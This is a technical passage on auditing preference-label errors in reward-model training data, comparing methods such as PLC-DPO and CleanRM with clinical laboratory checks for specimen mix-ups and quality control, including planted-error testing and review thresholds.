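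Confident learning, one of the earlier methods, relies on the text. It trains a classifier on part of the data, predicts labels for the rest and flags records to which the classifier confidently assigns a different label. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that implements confident learning, on five public datasets. In four of them, it flagged 1.4 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1 per cent of UltraFeedback, 39 per cent of HH-RLHF and 48 per cent of SHP, a dataset of human preferences.

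These figures can't be read as error rates. The count for HH-RLHF is 321,600 records, exactly twice its number of pairs, which suggests that the program judged each response separately. A mediocre answer that beat a terrible one would then look mislabelled. A low rate doesn't prove that the labels are good either, because it means that the classifier can predict them from the text, which would also be true if the annotators shared a bias.

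Another earlier step was to train an ensemble, which is a set of reward models that start from different random settings or learn from different parts of the data. If their scores for a pair vary widely, the reward gap is unreliable and an auditor should give it less weight. But the scores can also agree because all the models learned the same mistake, just as two blood samples drawn during one visit to the wrong patient can give matching results.

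Three methods published between May and October 2026 go further. The second comes from *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) and the third from *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the first paper.

| Method | Outside information | What it does with a suspect label |
|---|---|---|
| SelectiveRM (optimal transport) | A fixed model's measure of which texts are similar, and an estimate of the error rate | Leaves the record out |
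| PLC-DPO (posterior label correction) | A frozen copy of the starting model | Reverses the label or weakens its effect |
| CleanRM | A small set of verified labels | Corrects for the estimated error rate of similar records |

SelectiveRM and CleanRM work with single responses labeled good or bad, so an auditor would have to adapt them to preference pairs. Only PLC-DPO works on pairs without adaptation.

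SelectiveRM uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. One collection contains the records with their labels, and the other contains the same texts with the scores that the reward model currently predicts. The mismatch between a record and a prediction is small if the two texts are similar and the label is close to the predicted score. SelectiveRM has to match only a set share of the records, and it trains the reward model on those. A record whose label conflicts with the predictions for similar texts has a large mismatch, so it tends to be left out of the training.

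Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three training sets and measured how well reward models trained on them predicted the original labels in the test data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean squared error was 0.089 with ordinary training, 0.062 with the best alternative method and 0.057 with their method. On UltraFeedback, their method beat the best alternative by only 0.001. It worked best when the share of records to match was about one minus the error rate, which an auditor would not normally know. The similarity measure also came from an existing reward model, so it may have contained some information about which answers people prefer.

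**PLC-DPO.** This method corrects labels while a model trains with DPO. The evidence is each pair's DPO margin, which shows how far training has moved the model towards the labelled response. The program subtracts the running average of these margins and divides by their standard deviation. The result, $z$, determines three weights, which the program then scales so that they add up to 1:

$$w_{\text{clean}} = a\,e^{z/\tau}, \qquad w_{\text{flip}} = b\,e^{-z/\tau}, \qquad w_{\text{tie}} = c\,e^{-|z|/\tau'}$$

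The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ are starting weights, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ control how sharply the weights respond to the evidence. Training then combines three losses in these proportions: one reinforces the label, one reverses it, and one discourages a large margin in either direction. Margins are not very informative early in training, so the model starts with ordinary DPO and the correction is phased in, most strongly for pairs where one weight dominates. Without the delay and the weaker correction for less clear pairs, the average win rate in one set of tests dropped from 59 to 49 per cent.

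A reward model acting as judge preferred the answers of models trained with PLC-DPO to those of models trained with ordinary DPO in 60.5 per cent of comparisons, averaged across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The next-best method scored 55.5 per cent. PLC-DPO brought almost no gain on two fairly clean datasets, but its win rate rose to about 70 per cent after Cho and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the labels in those datasets. In a smaller check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also preferred PLC-DPO, in 57 per cent of comparisons on one benchmark and 61 per cent on another.

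PLC-DPO is better at training than at auditing. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the flip weight averaged 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others, and its AUROC was 0.73, far below that of the blood-count models. The weights also don't reliably show how many labels are wrong. In another test, with only 5 per cent of labels flipped on purpose, they added up to 26.5 per cent of the total. This may be partly because $z$ is measured relative to the average margin. If the average margin is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a negative $z$, which counts as evidence of a flip even though the model favours the labelled response. Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as a ground-truth audit.

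**CleanRM.** The third method needs the most from outside and is the closest to what a laboratory would do. It uses a set of labels that someone has verified, 5 per cent of the training data in the main experiments, to estimate how unreliable the other labels are:

1. A small network estimates two error rates for each record from its text. One, $\mu$, is the chance that a good response has a bad label, and the other, $\nu$, is the chance that a bad response has a good one.
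2. The method converts each label $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into $(r-\nu)/(1-\mu-\nu)$.
3. Optimal transport compares the converted labels with the verified labels of similar texts, and training adjusts the error rates until the two fit as closely as possible.
4. The reward model then trains with a loss that cancels the expected effect of the errors.

If both error rates are 10 per cent, a good label becomes 1.125 and a bad one −0.125. Neither value makes sense for a single record, but averaged across records they give the true share of good responses. CleanRM therefore corrects the training without identifying which labels are wrong. The estimated error rates are the useful part for an audit, because they could replace the single $\eta$ in the flip formula with a separate value for each record.

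Estimating a separate error rate for each record made a large difference. On HelpSteer, a dataset of graded responses, the reward model explained 34 per cent of the variation in the true labels, compared with 10 per cent for a version of CleanRM with one error rate for all records and 29 per cent for the best rival. On UltraFeedback, it beat the best rival by about 1 percentage point. Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models, and a safety score for one of these rose from 0.67 with ordinary training to 0.79.

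However, the simulated errors suited the method. Another reward model's predictions determined how likely each label was to flip, so the errors followed a pattern in the text that the small network could learn. Misclicks and faulty uploads produce no such pattern, so to estimate their rate the network would need the annotator, batch and software version from the provenance record.

### When the model has learned the errors

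The models that detect blood mix-ups learn from data that is almost entirely correct. Zhou and colleagues treated their original records as free of errors, and so did Sürmeli and colleagues. That assumption is close to true, since Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.32 mix-ups per 1,000 samples, of which 3.17 go unnoticed. A reward model, by contrast, may learn from data in which 10 or 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, and then be used to find those same errors.

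This can work if the errors are random, because correct labels then outnumber flipped ones on every kind of pair. The model learns the right preference, and the flipped labels contradict it. Song and colleagues' DPO model rejected most of the confirmed errors even though it had trained on them. To test whether early mistakes reinforce themselves, Cho and colleagues extended the period of ordinary DPO from 7 to 30 per cent of training, which gave the model more time to learn from flipped labels before correction began. Its ability to find them did not change. On 8,000 pairs that the model had not trained on, the flip weight also predicted fairly well (AUROC 0.78) whether a separate reward model would contradict the label.

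These tests do not cover systematic mislabelling. In the first section's example, 70 per cent of labels favoured flattery and the reward model learned a gap of 0.85. With $\eta = 0.1$, the flip formula then gives a 4.5 per cent chance that a label favouring flattery is a flip, and a 21 per cent chance that a label against it is. The honest labels therefore look the most suspicious, as they do in neighbour comparisons.

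Repeating the process makes this worse. Sürmeli and colleagues plan to use a trained model to remove suspected mix-ups from their data and then train it again, which seems sensible when more than 99 per cent of the samples are correct. With the flattery labels, deleting a third of the honest minority would raise the share that favours flattery from 70 to 78 per cent and the learned gap from 0.85 to 1.25. The remaining honest labels would then get an even higher estimated probability of being wrong in the next round.

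None of the three methods can detect annotators' shared bias by calculation alone. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM depends on correct labels being more consistent with similar texts than wrong ones are, but labels that reflect a shared bias are also very consistent. Cho and colleagues write that their margin may mislead when the model and its frozen copy share systematic errors. CleanRM could detect the bias, but only if the people who verify the small set don't share it. If a developer asks the same annotators to check their work more slowly under the same guidelines, the verified labels will probably still favor flattery.

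For a suspected bias, it may be cheaper to collect new labels only for pairs that test it. For example, people given different instructions could label a few hundred pairs in which one response flatters the user and the two are otherwise equally good. Their labels would show whether the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses reflects a real difference in quality.

### Minority preferences that look like mistakes

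The flip formula distinguishes a flipped label from one that records a minority preference only if $\eta$ counts flips and nothing else. Suppose 20 per cent of annotators prefer short answers, and the interface records every choice correctly. The reward model learns a gap of 1.39 in favour of the longer answer, so a label favouring the shorter one has $\Delta = -1.39$. If an auditor knows from the provenance records that flips affect 1 per cent of labels, the formula gives this label a 4 per cent chance of being a flip.

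An auditor without such records might estimate $\eta$ from disagreement. Agreement in HH-RLHF was 63 per cent. If everyone had the same preferences and only random flips caused the disagreement, each side would have to flip about a quarter of its labels. With $\eta = 0.25$, the formula gives the short-answer label a 57 per cent chance of being a flip. A program that reversed every label above 50 per cent would therefore reverse all the short-answer labels and remove the preference of a fifth of the annotators from the data. The mistake is to count disagreement twice, in the reward gap and in the flip rate.

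Some methods build this mistake into their definition of an error. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two appropriate responses, one offering practical help and the other empathy and reassurance. They acknowledge that neither quality is always more important. Yet in their example the "true preference" is for practical help, so the label of an annotator who values empathy more counts as noise. Whoever verifies the small clean set decides which preference counts as the true one.

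PLC-DPO's third category, the tie, weakens a disputed label without reversing it. Cho and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people labelled each pair. The average tie weight was 0.081 when all of them agreed, 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie. The averages rise in the expected order, but the differences are too small to sort individual pairs. A tie also misrepresents two groups with strong and opposite preferences, because it trains the model to have no preference.

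An auditor who knows which annotator gave each label could improve the estimate by using the idea behind the delta check, that a patient's own earlier results are the best comparison for a new one. If annotator 31 has chosen the shorter answer in 80 per cent of earlier comparisons, another choice of the shorter answer is no reason for suspicion, even if it is unusual in the dataset as a whole. The auditor would add a term for the annotator's tendencies to the reward gap before computing the probability of a flip. A sudden run of long answers from the same person would then stand out, and might mean that the interface had started to swap left and right. The method needs enough earlier labels from each annotator, and it would treat a person's consistent carelessness as a preference.

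## Testing a check with planted errors and counting its false alarms

Nobody can directly count the errors that a check misses in ordinary work, because an unnoticed error looks like a correct result. Laboratories therefore plant errors, record where they are, and count how many the check finds. They also count its false alarms, the correct results that it flags. When errors are rare, the number of false alarms usually determines whether the check is worth running.

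### Swapping results between patients

Ovens and Naugler (2012), in *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?*, planted mix-ups to test delta checks for five substances:

1. They collected about 8,000 pairs of results per substance from hospital patients in Calgary, Canada, who had the same test twice within 96 hours.
2. A program exchanged some of the second results between patients, so that 1 per cent were wrong, and the positions of the errors were known.
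3. They ran six versions of the delta check on every pair and compared the flags with the known errors.
4. They repeated this ten times with different swaps and averaged the results, because some swaps are easier to find than others.

Four of the checks appear below. The last two columns follow from the sensitivity and specificity that Ovens and Naugler measured.

| The check flags... | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right if 1 result in 100 is wrong | Flags that are right if 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
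|---|---|---|---|---|
| a creatinine change above 50% | 26.0% | 97.8% | 11% | 1.2% |
| a creatinine change above a low daily limit | 82.8% | 50.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| a sodium change above 7 mmol/L | 20.4% | 97.4% | 7% | 0.8% |
| a potassium change above 20% | 18.6% | 93.6% | 3% | 0.3% |

Ovens and Naugler give higher figures for the "best delta check", 58 per cent and 12 per cent. But no single check had both the sensitivity and the specificity they used. The sensitivity, 82.8 per cent, came from the second creatinine check, and the specificity, 99.4 per cent, came from a sodium check that found only 2.8 per cent of the mix-ups. They concluded that the positive predictive value is very low in practice, and the corrected figures strengthen that conclusion.

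The patients' real results may already have contained a few mix-ups. The test treats these as correct, so flagging one counts as a false alarm. Ovens and Naugler planted mix-ups in 1 per cent of the results because that was well above any reasonable estimate of the real rate. If the real rate were one in 3,000, 8,000 results would contain about three real mix-ups, too few to matter beside the 80 planted ones.

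Planted errors should also resemble real ones. A nurse is more likely to confuse two patients on the same ward than two picked at random from the hospital, and patients on the same ward may have similar results. In the Clinical Chemistry interview, Graham describes swapping results only between children who had blood counts in the same department around the same time.

Even a perfect score covers only the kinds of error that someone planted. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a robot that sorts blood tubes and looks for faulty ones. It was 99.98 per cent accurate in 5,000 trials and found every faulty tube, but the trials used 1,000 tubes and seven scenarios chosen in advance. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad warn against expecting the same performance in routine use.

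The alternative to planting errors is to collect real ones, as Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro did with 43 erroneous reports, but such a collection leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

### When half the results are wrong

Several of the studies in the previous section swapped half of the results, since a model needs many examples of an error to learn what it looks like. Farrell (2023), in *A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood*, a podcast interview, puts the real rate of mix-ups at about 0.03 per cent. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common errors are, but the positive predictive value does. If $p$ is the share of wrong records, then

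$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity})}$$

The table shows what a check with a sensitivity and specificity of 92 per cent would flag in a million records. Those figures are realistic, since Farrell's earlier neural network was right about 92 per cent of the time when half the results were swapped.

| Wrong records | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
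|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (half) | 460,000 | 40,000 | 92% |
| 200,000 (20%) | 184,000 | 64,000 | 74% |
| 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | 920 | 79,920 | 1.1% |
| 250 (1 in 4,000) | 230 | 79,980 | 0.3% |

The error rate in the last row is close to the one mix-up in 3,500 that Graham cites. At that rate, staff would have to open about 350 flagged results to find one error. Farrell calculated that even with a sensitivity and specificity of 99 per cent, only 3 per cent of a model's flags would be right at the real rate of mix-ups.

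The scores of such a model also need adjusting for how rare mix-ups are. If half of its training examples were mix-ups, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 only where half of all samples are mix-ups. At one mix-up in 3,500, the prior odds are 1 to 3,499, so the same score gives odds of 99 to 3,499, or a probability of 2.8 per cent. A flagged sample would need a score of about 0.9989 to have a one in five chance of being a mix-up.

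AUROC hides the problem because it doesn't depend on the error rate. In *Highly accurate and explainable detection of specimen mix-up*, Mitani and colleagues (2020) trained a model on each patient's four most recent sets of results, after shuffling some of the latest sets between patients. They compared it with ordinary delta checks and an index that combines the changes in all the substances. Lorde and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.938 for the delta checks, 0.982 for the index and 0.998 for the model. All three are high, but the corresponding positive predictive values were 0.4, 2 and 44 per cent.

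These values must assume that mix-ups are rare. If half the results were swapped, a method with an AUROC of 0.938 could hardly be wrong in 99.6 per cent of its flags. AUROC covers every threshold, including many that no laboratory would use. If one sample in 1,000 is a mix-up, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of correct samples causes ten false alarms for every error in the data. Only the part of the curve with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent matters, and two methods can differ greatly there while their AUROCs are almost equal.

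### Flags in working laboratories

Results from working laboratories match the arithmetic. In *Delta check practices and outcomes*, Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017) asked 49 laboratories to record what happened after delta checks raised flags. Among 4,505 testing episodes with at least one flag, the laboratories found 12 mislabelled specimens, or one for every 375 episodes, and 222 other testing problems, mainly interference, contamination and clotted blood. In 56 per cent of episodes, the laboratory reported the result unchanged and without comment.

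The true number of mislabelled specimens was probably higher. Ford (2015), who interviewed Schifman and Talbert about the survey, reports that laboratories did nothing about almost a quarter of the episodes. When they investigated, they checked the current specimen 36 times as often as the previous one, although the previous specimen was involved in 24 per cent of the testing problems. But even if the laboratories missed three mislabelled specimens for each one they found, only about 1 per cent of the episodes would have involved a mislabelled specimen.

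*Determining the utility of creatinine delta checks*, a narrower study, had a similar result. It examined 254 flags for creatinine changes of at least 60 per cent. Disease or dialysis explained 91 per cent of the flags, and laboratory error explained three, which came from two incidents.

A model can do much better than these checks if staff look only at its highest scores. In the paper the podcast discusses, Farrell, Makuni and colleagues (2023) ran a model for 22 weeks on 38,187 blood counts that had already passed the laboratory's usual checks. Each week they took the five samples the model scored as most suspicious and compared blood groups and other inherited markers on the red cells with those in the patient's previous sample. This confirmed 12 mix-ups among 110 samples, a positive predictive value of 10.9 per cent. Those 12 alone were 0.03 per cent of the blood counts, so unless the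 model found every mix-up, the real rate was higher than the estimate Farrell gives in the interview.

Doctors in Philadelphia told Graham's team that about 20 per cent of alerts would have to be right for them to pay attention. The team therefore tested its model on a second set of data with few planted mix-ups. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, the share of alerts that were right in that test (the positive predictive value) ranged from 1 to 75 per cent, depending only on the threshold and on which version of the blood count the model used.

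### How many preference labels are wrong?

Wrong labels seem to be far more common than wrong blood, but estimates for the same dataset vary widely.

| Dataset | Method | Share of suspect labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Cleanlab, run by Pan and colleagues | 39% |
| HH-RLHF | Gemini judged records chosen at random (Song and colleagues) | 15% |
| UltraFeedback | Cleanlab, run by Pan and colleagues | 6% |
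| UltraFeedback | A separate reward model preferred the other response (Cho and colleagues) | 23% |

The spread arises partly because Cleanlab judged single responses while the other methods judged pairs, and partly because of how Cleanlab counts errors. For each label, it takes the records that carry the label and averages the probability its classifier gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold. Cleanlab flags a record as possibly mislabelled if the record's probability for the other label exceeds that other label's threshold.

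If the classifier can't predict the labels at all and its probabilities scatter around 50 per cent, both bars will be close to 50 per cent, and about half the records will clear the bar for the label they weren't given. Cleanlab's figure for SHP, 48 per cent, is close to what such a classifier would produce. Its figure for HelpSteer, whose annotators graded responses for helpfulness, is 3.6 per cent, perhaps mainly because those labels are easier to predict.

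Annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake, which makes their labels hard to guess. In MultiPref, which has several labels per pair, Cho and colleagues found that the labels were unanimous for 4,413 of 10,461 pairs (42 per cent). In another 46 per cent at least one annotator dissented, and in the remaining 12 per cent the most common verdict was a tie. Any method that compares labels with the usual choice will count some of these minority views as errors.

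To estimate the share of real slips, an auditor could show annotators some of their own pairs again. Annotators should usually repeat a choice they meant to make, but not a slip of the mouse. If each label is a slip with probability $e$, the two labels differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a reversal rate of 6 per cent implies that about 3 per cent of labels are slips. This estimate is an upper limit, because people also change their minds about close calls. It doesn't include mistakes that a person makes consistently.

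### Which faults justify reviewing single records

At these rates, even a mediocre check finds many errors. To find one, a reviewer whose judgements matched Gemini's would need to open about seven random records in HH-RLHF, or about three that Song and colleagues' audit had flagged.

Finding errors is worthwhile only if correcting them helps. A laboratory might reasonably investigate hundreds of flagged results to find one mix-up, because a single mix-up can kill a patient. In the experiments by Wu and by Song and colleagues, flipping or correcting thousands of training labels changed overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, so a single flipped label does almost no harm. Reading ordinary training pairs one by one to find scattered errors is therefore probably a poor use of time, even though the errors are common enough to find.

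Reviewing individual records makes more sense for test sets, where each error distorts a score that people use to compare models. Ye and colleagues found problems with 27 per cent of the test questions in MedCalc-Bench, and a physician could settle the answers to most of these. Individual review also makes more sense for small sets of verified labels used to correct a larger dataset, and for rare safety topics where a handful of examples may determine what the model learns.

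Software faults can be rare in a dataset but common in one batch. Suppose a dataset has a million labels, and a faulty interface reverses a fifth of the labels in one batch of 5,000. That is 1,000 wrong labels, or one in 1,000 overall. Across the whole dataset, the check from the table above would also raise 80,000 false flags, making the wrong labels hard to find. Within the batch, it would raise 1,240 flags, of which 920, or 74 per cent, are right. A normal batch of the same size would have 400 flags. An auditor who counts flags by batch would notice the high count at once, and after reading a few records could correct the rest with a script.

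Checks that depend on judgement are poorly suited to finding errors that are both rare and scattered. When one item in 1,000 has an error, the same check raises 88 flags per error. Rules with almost no false alarms, such as comparing content hashes with the annotator's logged choice, are still worth running.

### Planting errors in training data

An auditor can test a check for preference data much as Ovens and Naugler tested delta checks, by planting errors in the data. If the check uses a reward model, the auditor has to plant the errors before that model is trained, because in real use it would have learned from the wrong labels too. The auditor should keep a list of the planted errors in a separate file and use it to restore the original labels before the real training run.

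How many planted errors a check finds also depends on the stage at which they enter. If the auditor reverses labels in the finished dataset but leaves the provenance log alone, comparing the dataset with the log will find every reversal. This correctly imitates a faulty conversion script. To imitate an annotator who clicked on the wrong response, the auditor has to change the logged choice as well, and the comparison will then find none of the errors.

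The simplest planted error is a random flip. Cho and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair with a fixed probability, between 5 and 30 per cent. Random flips are easy to make and count, but they make a check look better than it is, because most of them land on pairs where one response is clearly better and the reversed label is obviously wrong.

Real annotators mostly make mistakes when the two responses are close in quality or the flaw is hard to see. Suppose a check finds 95 per cent of flipped labels on easy pairs and 20 per cent on hard ones. If 80 per cent of pairs are easy, a test that flips labels at random gives a sensitivity of 80 per cent. But if 80 per cent of real errors are on hard pairs, the check finds only 35 per cent of all real errors.

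Cho and colleagues' results suggest that the difference can be at least this large. When they flipped 20 per cent of labels at random, their method ranked flipped pairs above the others with an AUROC of 0.73. When they flipped the same share among what they call hard pairs, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. With 5 per cent of such flips it was 0.29, so the method usually rated flipped pairs as less suspicious than untouched ones. This may be because the model already leaned towards the worse response in these pairs, so flipping the label made it agree with the model. Wu's experiment with small-margin pairs showed that such errors also do more damage than random flips.

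An auditor could plant flips on hard items by choosing pairs on which annotators disagreed, or pairs with nearly equal scores. If the scores come from the model that the check relies on, the test will be partly circular, so they should come from a different model.

A consistent bias takes more planning. The auditor picks one source, such as an annotator or a labelling model, and changes its labels according to a rule, such as always preferring the response that flatters the user. The auditor then repeats the test with the source supplying more and more of the labels on the affected pairs, to find roughly how widespread the bias can become before the check stops detecting it. If every other source rejects flattery and the biased one supplies 5 per cent of the labels, a reward model should learn a gap of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.9, against flattery, and the biased labels will stand out. At 30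 per cent the gap shrinks to 0.85. At 60 per cent it is −0.41, and the check starts to flag the honest labels.

Planting errors is harder in preference data than in blood results because so many labels may already be wrong. If 10 per cent are wrong, about one planted flip in ten will turn a wrong label into a right one. The existing errors also make the check's specificity look lower than it is. In 10,000 untouched records, a check with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent flags 800 of the 1,000 existing errors and 450 of the 9,000 correct labels. If the auditor counts all 1,250 as false alarms, the specificity appears to be 87.5 per cent. It is therefore better to plant errors in a few thousand pairs that several people have verified, or to recheck a sample of the supposed false alarms.

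The number of planted errors limits the precision of the result. With 100 planted errors and a measured sensitivity of 80 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The auditors in these tests plant errors at random or by a simple rule. A saboteur would choose records differently, so none of the tests measures protection against deliberate attacks.

### Known-answer items and blind samples

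An auditor can also test the people and software that produce the labels. Clinical laboratories do this through proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends them samples of known content and checks their results against that content. Staff may handle a test sample more carefully than usual if they recognise it, so a blind sample is sent under an invented patient's name to look like a routine specimen. It also goes through registration and reporting, so it can reveal mistakes there as well as in the measurement.

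Annotation projects often use known-answer items, also called gold questions, in the same way. The organisers take pairs whose correct label they already know and mix them, unannounced, into an annotator's ordinary work. In such a pair, one response might contain an incorrect sum or ignore half of the request. The items should look like the rest of the work, and the organisers should replace them regularly because annotators may remember them or warn each other about them.

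The better response should appear on the left in half the items and on the right in the other half. An interface that always saved "left" would then record the correct answer only when the better response was on the left. The organisers should also follow each item into the finished dataset. If a choice is correct in the log but wrong in the dataset, the fault is in the software. The equivalent in a laboratory would be measuring a blind sample correctly but reporting the result under another name.

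A short test can miss careless work. An annotator who gets 10 per cent of labels wrong has a 12 per cent chance of answering 20 items perfectly. With 100 items, that chance is negligible, and the annotator's measured error rate will usually be within 6 percentage points of the truth. Detecting rare faults takes far more items. If software reverses one label in 1,000 at random, an auditor needs to check about 3,000 items to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one reversal.

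Known-answer items have the same weakness as random flips, since a pair with an indisputable answer is usually easy. An annotator with a perfect score is paying attention but may still judge difficult pairs badly. Organisers can include harder items, such as a long proof with one false step, as long as an expert can demonstrate the answer. Pairs that depend on taste have no correct answer, and marking annotators against the majority would penalise honest dissent.

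### Setting the threshold

Once a check assigns each record a probability of being wrong, someone has to decide how high that probability must be before a person looks. If a review costs $c$ and leaving an error in place costs $L$, a review is worthwhile on average when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

assuming that the reviewer will recognise the error. If a review costs £1 and a wrong label in a test set does £10 of damage, reviewers should open every record with a probability above 10 per cent. If a review costs £50 and a missed mix-up costs £100,000 on average, the threshold is 0.05 per cent. These costs are invented, and the cost of a miss will always be a rough guess, but a guess within a factor of two or three is enough to tell these cases apart.

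The formula applies to the least suspicious record that gets a flag. The average over all flags can mislead, as the two thresholds Farrell proposes for his model show. The stricter threshold flags 4 samples in 10,000, and 60 per cent of those are mix-ups, so it finds 2.4. That is three quarters of what the looser threshold finds, so the looser one finds 3.2. Farrell says more than 10 per cent of the looser threshold's flags are right, so it flags fewer than 32 samples in 10,000. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one could therefore add almost 28 flags and find 0.8 more mix-ups, or about 35 flags for each extra mix-up. Farrell expects transfusion departments to prefer the looser threshold and busy haematology laboratories the stricter one, which fits the difference in how serious a missed mix-up would be for each.

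Review capacity sets a second limit. In the last row of the earlier table, about 0.3 per cent of flags were right, which is above the 0.05 per cent threshold for the invented mix-up costs. On average those flags would be worth reviewing, but a laboratory with a million samples a year would have to review 220 a day. Combining the two limits gives a workable rule:

1. Convert the scores into probabilities at the real error rate, and check them against planted errors or verified records. When Tortosa-Carreres and colleagues recalibrated their model, false alarms fell and sensitivity dropped only slightly.
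2. Calculate the cost threshold, $c/L$.
3. Rank the records from most to least suspicious, and find the probability at which the reviewers would run out of time.
4. Use whichever of these two thresholds is higher.

Suppose reviewers can open 500 records a week and the cost threshold is 10 per cent. If 300 records are above it, they should review only those. If 700 are above it, they should review the 500 with the highest probabilities, and if the 500th has a probability of 14 per cent, that is the threshold for the week. The other 200 records were also worth reviewing, so a backlog like this every week is a reason to hire more reviewers or to prevent more errors at the source.

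Reviewers should also read a random sample of the records that the check did not flag. If they read 300 and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the unflagged records are wrong. That may be enough for an auditor of preference labels, but it is almost useless for specimen mix-ups, because 1 per cent is many times their usual rate.

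## Watching averages for systematic error

Each check so far flags single records that seem wrong, so an error that shifts every record slightly can escape all of them. Suppose an analyser starts to read creatinine 15 per cent too high. A patient whose level is still 80 now gets a result of 92, which is plausible, and the change is smaller than the 19 per cent reference change value that Yilmaz and colleagues calculated. Likewise, if annotators start to choose longer answers a little more often, each label is still one that a sensible person could have given. Detecting either error requires looking at many records together.

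### Control samples

Laboratories usually check for errors with control material, a manufactured sample with a known target value. Staff run it at set intervals and compare the result with the target. Under the simplest rule, they stop and investigate if the result is more than three standard deviations from the target.

That rule detects large errors quickly and small ones slowly. Walker, Pearson and Schmidt (2020), in *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control*, simulated it with a million measurements for each size of error. A shift of four standard deviations caused an alarm in 84 per cent of runs, a shift of two in 16 per cent, and a shift of one in 2.3 per cent, which means the first alarm comes after 44 runs on average. Most chemistry sections run controls once a day, according to Westgard QC's *The 2021 QC Survey Results for Chemistry*, so a shift of one standard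 deviation could go undetected for six weeks. Adding four rules, such as stopping when two results in a row are more than two standard deviations off on the same side, raised the detection rate for that shift to 7.7 per cent but more than doubled the false alarms.

*Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control* describes two other weaknesses of control material. An error that begins just after a control run affects every patient tested before the next run, and manufactured material doesn't always react in the analyser as real blood does. Lorde and colleagues add that after a failed control, staff may have to repeat every analysis since the last control that passed and phone doctors whose patients' results have changed.

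### Running averages and cumulative sums

Patient results cost nothing extra and arrive all day, so a laboratory can also watch their average. Nearly 70 per cent of the chemistry sections in Westgard QC's survey used no such method. A simple moving average is the mean of, say, the last 50 results. The exponentially weighted moving average gives more weight to recent results:

$$M_i = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)M_{i-1}$$

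Here $x_i$ is the newest result, or the mean of the newest batch, and $\lambda$ is its weight. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the newest value counts for 20 per cent of the average, the one before it for 16 per cent, and so on. The laboratory investigates when $M_i$ goes outside

$$\mu \pm L\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left(1-(1-\lambda)^{2i}\right)}$$

where $\mu$ is the normal mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single $x_i$, and $L$ is usually 3. The last bracket matters only for the first few values, after which it is practically 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the square root is then one third, so the limits are three times as narrow as those for single values.

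A smaller weight can reveal smaller shifts but makes the average slower to react. For individual patient results, *Comparative study on the quality control effectiveness of AI-PBRTQC and traditional PBRTQC* found that weights of 0.02 to 0.05 worked best. The method also works for comparing organisations. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* describes a network of research laboratories that tracked stroke volume at each site with a weight of 0.15. When one laboratory went outside the limits, the coordinators met its surgical team to look for a cause, such as new equipment.

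A cumulative sum adds up the deviations instead of averaging them:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - \mu - k)$$

The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and $S_i$ triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit $h$. A second sum tracks downward shifts. *A 25-year Experience in Quality Assurance*, on a long-running study in Tehran, sets $k$ at half a standard deviation and $h$ at five standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation then adds half a standard deviation per run, so the alarm comes after about ten runs instead of 44.

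None of this helps with a single mislabelled tube, because one wrong result barely moves an average of many.

### Separating a faulty analyser from a change in patients

The average can also move because the patients have changed. *Next-Generation Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Models*, by Duan, Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of early-morning samples, which cause false alarms because they mostly come from hospital patients with higher values. Wider limits would stop the alarms but hide small errors.

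Sampson, Gounden and colleagues (2015), in *CUSUM-Logistic Regression analysis for the rapid detection of errors*, dealt with this by using one model to predict each of 14 blood test results from the other 13. A second model combined the predicted result, the measured result, the day of the week and the time of day into a probability of error. The program subtracted the average probability for good data from each of these probabilities and kept a running total, which it reset to zero at midnight.

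For albumin, the method found 98 per cent of the simulated errors, compared with 61 per cent for a simpler version. Across all the tests, the difference was smaller, at 97 and 87.5 per cent, but the full method needed an average of only 20 samples instead of 53. Sampson and colleagues had set the thresholds for a specificity of only 90 per cent, so a laboratory could expect regular false alarms.

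Regression-adjusted averages, which Duan and others introduced in 2021, use the same idea. A regression predicts each result from the patient's sex, diagnosis, department and whether the patient is staying in hospital. The laboratory then averages the differences between actual and predicted results, which change much less than the raw results when the mix of patients changes. Lorde and colleagues report how many patients received wrong results before the best version of each method detected an error at the limit of what is tolerable. With regression adjustment, the number fell from 200 to 56 for creatinine and from 83 to 57 for sodium. No version was good at detecting random errors in individual results.

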